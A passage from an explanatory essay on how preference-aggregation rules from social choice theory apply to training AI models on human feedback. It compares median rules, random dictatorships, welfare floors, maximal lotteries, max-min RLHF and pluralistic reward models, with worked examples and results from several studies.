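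This approach also relies on the median being close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points to users on average but −1 to the median user, and collecting more feedback doesn't close that gap. The median stops people from exaggerating, but it also stops them from showing that they honestly care a great deal, so influence moves to the majority on each feature.

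### Votes, lotteries and limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a larger family of strategyproof rules when a model repeatedly chooses between two responses. People vote on every choice, and the rule may turn the votes into a probability of choosing each response in any way, as long as extra support never lowers a response's probability and unanimous support makes it win. Majority voting on each choice qualifies, and so does a random dictatorship. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because every choice has two options and a vote on one choice doesn't affect the others. The restriction to two options is also the main limit of the result, since a chatbot has practically endless possible answers.

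Under a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one person to decide, and the developer sets each person's chance of being picked before seeing any labels. Someone who labelled 20 comparisons can have as much influence as someone who labelled 2,000, whereas pooled training gives people influence in proportion to their share of the labels. The developer doesn't need to train a separate model for each person, because a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery, exactly or as closely as desired.

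But a random dictatorship does not guarantee any fixed share of the best possible average. Suppose one person in ten gains 10 points when the model picks *a* over *b*, and the other nine each lose 1. Picking *a* is better by an average of 0.1 points per person. A random dictatorship with equal weights picks *a* only 10% of the time, so it does worse on average than a coin flip.

Preferences this lopsided didn't dominate the four sets of real choices Wojtowicz and colleagues examined. The table compares an equal-weight random dictatorship with the model that maximizes average welfare. The last column shows how often the estimated preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

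| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The lottery loses more welfare where people disagree more. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the estimated preferences barely predicted individual choices and their probability forecasts did worse than a constant guess of 50%. All four figures also depend on adding up welfare across people, which assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. Anyone who agrees with Muandet that differences in welfare aren't comparable between people would reject a comparison based on these totals.

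The same framework can limit harm. The developer sets a floor for each person's welfare, measured against a model that chooses at random, and maximizes average welfare subject to those floors. Suppose nine people gain 1 point when the model picks *a* over *b*, and a tenth loses 4. Compared with choosing at random, always picking *a* raises average welfare by 0.25 points, but the tenth person loses 2. If nobody may lose more than 1 point, the model can pick *a* at most 75% of the time, which halves the average gain. If nobody may lose anything, the model must choose at random.

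A floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, the tenth person gets 2.25 times the weight of each other person. A floor is less drastic than a veto over each choice, because a person's gain on one choice can offset their loss on another.

On the chatbot data, floors removed the worst losses, but average satisfaction fell as the floors rose. A few people accounted for most of this drop, and removing one of them from the data benefited everyone else. A developer judged on average satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave out the people whom the floors protect.

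### Lotteries that favour majorities

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a different use of chance. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery beats it by majority vote on average. If M(*x*, *y*) is the number of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*, a lottery π is maximal if

Σ π(*x*) M(*x*, *y*) π′(*y*) ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′

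where the sum runs over all pairs of options. In the loan cycle, where *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a* by equal margins, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

When the margins differ, the maximal lottery gives the options different probabilities. For the 23 voters, it picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. B does well because only one option beats it, and by a single vote. A random dictatorship with equal weights would follow each option's share of first-place votes, picking B 39% of the time, A 35% and C 26%.

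Maximal lotteries give a probability of 1 to any option that beats every other option in a majority vote. If 51% of annotators put the same response first, the lottery never picks the favourites of the other 49%, whereas a random dictatorship would pick them 49% of the time. Maximal lotteries thus protect majorities against losing to a Borda winner, but they don't protect minorities.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, for its favourite colour and training it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. In the original colour example, standard training made the model answer red almost every time, while a method that approximates maximal lotteries made it answer blue, the majority's favourite. In a three-way cycle, the model gave one arbitrary colour after standard training, but gave each colour about a third of the time after the other method. The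 experiment confirms the theory for one question with three possible answers, a much easier case than open-ended conversation.

The lottery avoids an oligarchy because it breaks ties without giving the final choice to the developer or a veto to any annotator. If 99 of 100 people put *x* first, *x* wins with certainty, whatever the last person wants. The lottery also never picks an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. The fixed-agenda theorem therefore implies that the rule violates weak independence, if we count every option with a positive probability as chosen.

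The loan example confirms this. With the original rankings, response *a* wins with certainty. If Ben moves *c* from last place to first, the majorities form a cycle and *b* wins with probability one third, although nobody has changed how they rank *a* against *b*.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives, but this is true only in the narrower sense that a majority comparison between two lotteries doesn't depend on how people rank options outside them. These comparisons can form cycles, so the group may still have no coherent ranking. But there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats, which is enough for a model that samples its responses.

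Choosing by lottery doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Gibbard's 1977 proof that if people may have any preferences, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lotteries that follow unanimous preferences. Suppose Ana values responses *a*, *b* and *c* in the cycle at 10, 8 and 0, so the equal lottery is worth 6 to her. If she falsely reports *b*, *a*, *c*, response *b* beats both of the others and wins with certainty, which is worth 8 to her.

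### When the worst-off group decides

Majority margins don't show how strongly people feel, and pooled labels show it poorly. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang study the resulting loss in average welfare in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves.

An example shows how pooled training can produce a high ratio. Suppose 31% of annotators value *a* at 10 points and *b* at 0, while the other 69% value *b* at 1 point and *a* at 0. If they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, *a* gets 49.6% of the labels, so a model that maximizes reward always gives *b*. But *b* is worth only 0.69 points on average and *a* is worth 3.1, so the ratio is 4.5. If the smaller group valued *a* at 100 points, the ratio would be 45, but the labels would hardly change, because that group already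 picks *a* almost every time. In the original case, a model that reproduced the split in the labels would average about 1.9 points, which is better than maximizing reward.

Max-min training goes to the opposite extreme. Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward model can't represent diverse preferences, so they learn one for each group. They then train the language model to maximize

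min_u F_u(π) − β D(π, π_ref)

F_u(π) is the average reward that group *u* gets from model π, and the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger β makes this penalty larger. The principle comes from egalitarian theories of social choice, in which the measure of an outcome is how the worst-off person fares.

Ignoring the penalty, suppose a group with 99% of annotators values *a* at 10 and *b* at 3, while a group with the other 1% values *a* at 2 and *b* at 3. The lowest value either group gives is 2 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so the model gives *b*. Compared with *a*, this is one point better for the small group and seven points worse for the large one. The small group would have the same influence if it were a tenth or a thousandth of this size.

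A veto holder can only stop an option from being the sole winner. The small group here gets its preferred response, so its power is closer to a dictator's, but it lasts only while the group is worst off. If we add a response *c* worth 4 to the large group and 6 to the small one, the small group would like *c* every time, but the large group would then be worse off than the small one. The best model therefore gives *c* 80% of the time and *a* 20%, and both groups average 5.2.

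*MPO* (2025) connects max-min training to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Each set of weights has a best achievable total, and max-min training corresponds to the weights that make this total smallest, so the developer doesn't choose them. *MPO* describes the result as respecting diverse preferences "without favoring specific groups". The formula itself favors no group, but depending on the groups' preferences, it may put most of the weight on one of them. In the first example, it puts at least seven eighths of the weight on the small group.

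Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off. If we add 10 to both of the small group's scores in the first example, they become 12 and 13 and fit the group's labels equally well. The large group is then worst off under both responses, and the rule switches to *a*. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group, and that decision can change which response the rule picks.

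Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that *MaxMin-RLHF* is also not strategyproof, meaning that a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose option *a* is worth 5 to one group and 6 to another, while option *b* is worth 4 to the first and 9 to the second. The rule picks *a*. But if the second group claims *a* is worth only 1, the rule picks *b* 44% of the time, which raises that group's true average value from 6 to 7.3.

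### Several reward models instead of one

A developer could also preserve disagreement among annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira, replaces the single reward model with several. The models are calibrated on a pair of responses if the share of models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

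No single set of scores can match all three two-to-one majorities in the loan cycle, but three reward models match them exactly if one ranks the responses as Ana does, one as Ben does and one as Chloe does.

This keeps minority views in the system but doesn't determine who gets which answer. If the developer draws one of the reward models at random for each conversation, the result is a random dictatorship among reward models. If users choose the model, each can get their favourite answer, provided one of the models matches their preferences.

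Different sets of reward models can also match the annotators' split on every pair of responses. Suppose annotators split evenly on all three pairs drawn from responses *a*, *b* and *c*. Two models that rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a* match those splits, but so do two that rank them *a*, *c*, *b* and *b*, *c*, *a*. If each model gives its top response, *b* never appears with the first two models and appears half the time with the second two. Pairwise shares alone can't determine which two models better represent the annotators.

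### Who chooses the rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that the best rule depends on the setting, so developers should work out which properties matter in each one. Protection against people who vote from several accounts matters online, but not at a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. Equal treatment of voters is standard in a democracy, but developers may want to give experienced annotators more weight. Where groups disagree strongly, separate models may serve them better than a compromise, although models with different goals could come into conflict.

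They also suggest ways to make the rule explicit. A developer could ask a jury to rank the same responses, combine the rankings by a stated rule and train the reward model on the result. It could also train a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the people affected. This could give a say to people who never labelled anything, but their votes would be a model's guesses, and someone would have to choose the characteristics and the sample.

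One objection is that whoever chooses the rule gains the influence it was meant to spread. Someone who had seen the 23 rankings could make any of the three options win by choosing among the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs. Under max-min training, that person could define the groups and decide where each group's scale starts. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that weights and floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but answer that pooled training already sets weights through the choice of annotators, and that their approach at least makes the consequences visible enough to dispute.

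That is a good reason to prefer an explicit rule, but it doesn't settle who should choose the rule. Fixing the rule before anyone sees the labels would make it harder to pick one that produces a particular winner. The chooser could still favour majorities by using a maximal lottery, small groups by using max-min training, or people with strong preferences by maximizing average welfare.

The evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and small experiments. Kleine Buening, Wojtowicz, Maura-Rivero, Conitzer and their colleagues don't report a deployed model that uses any of these rules.
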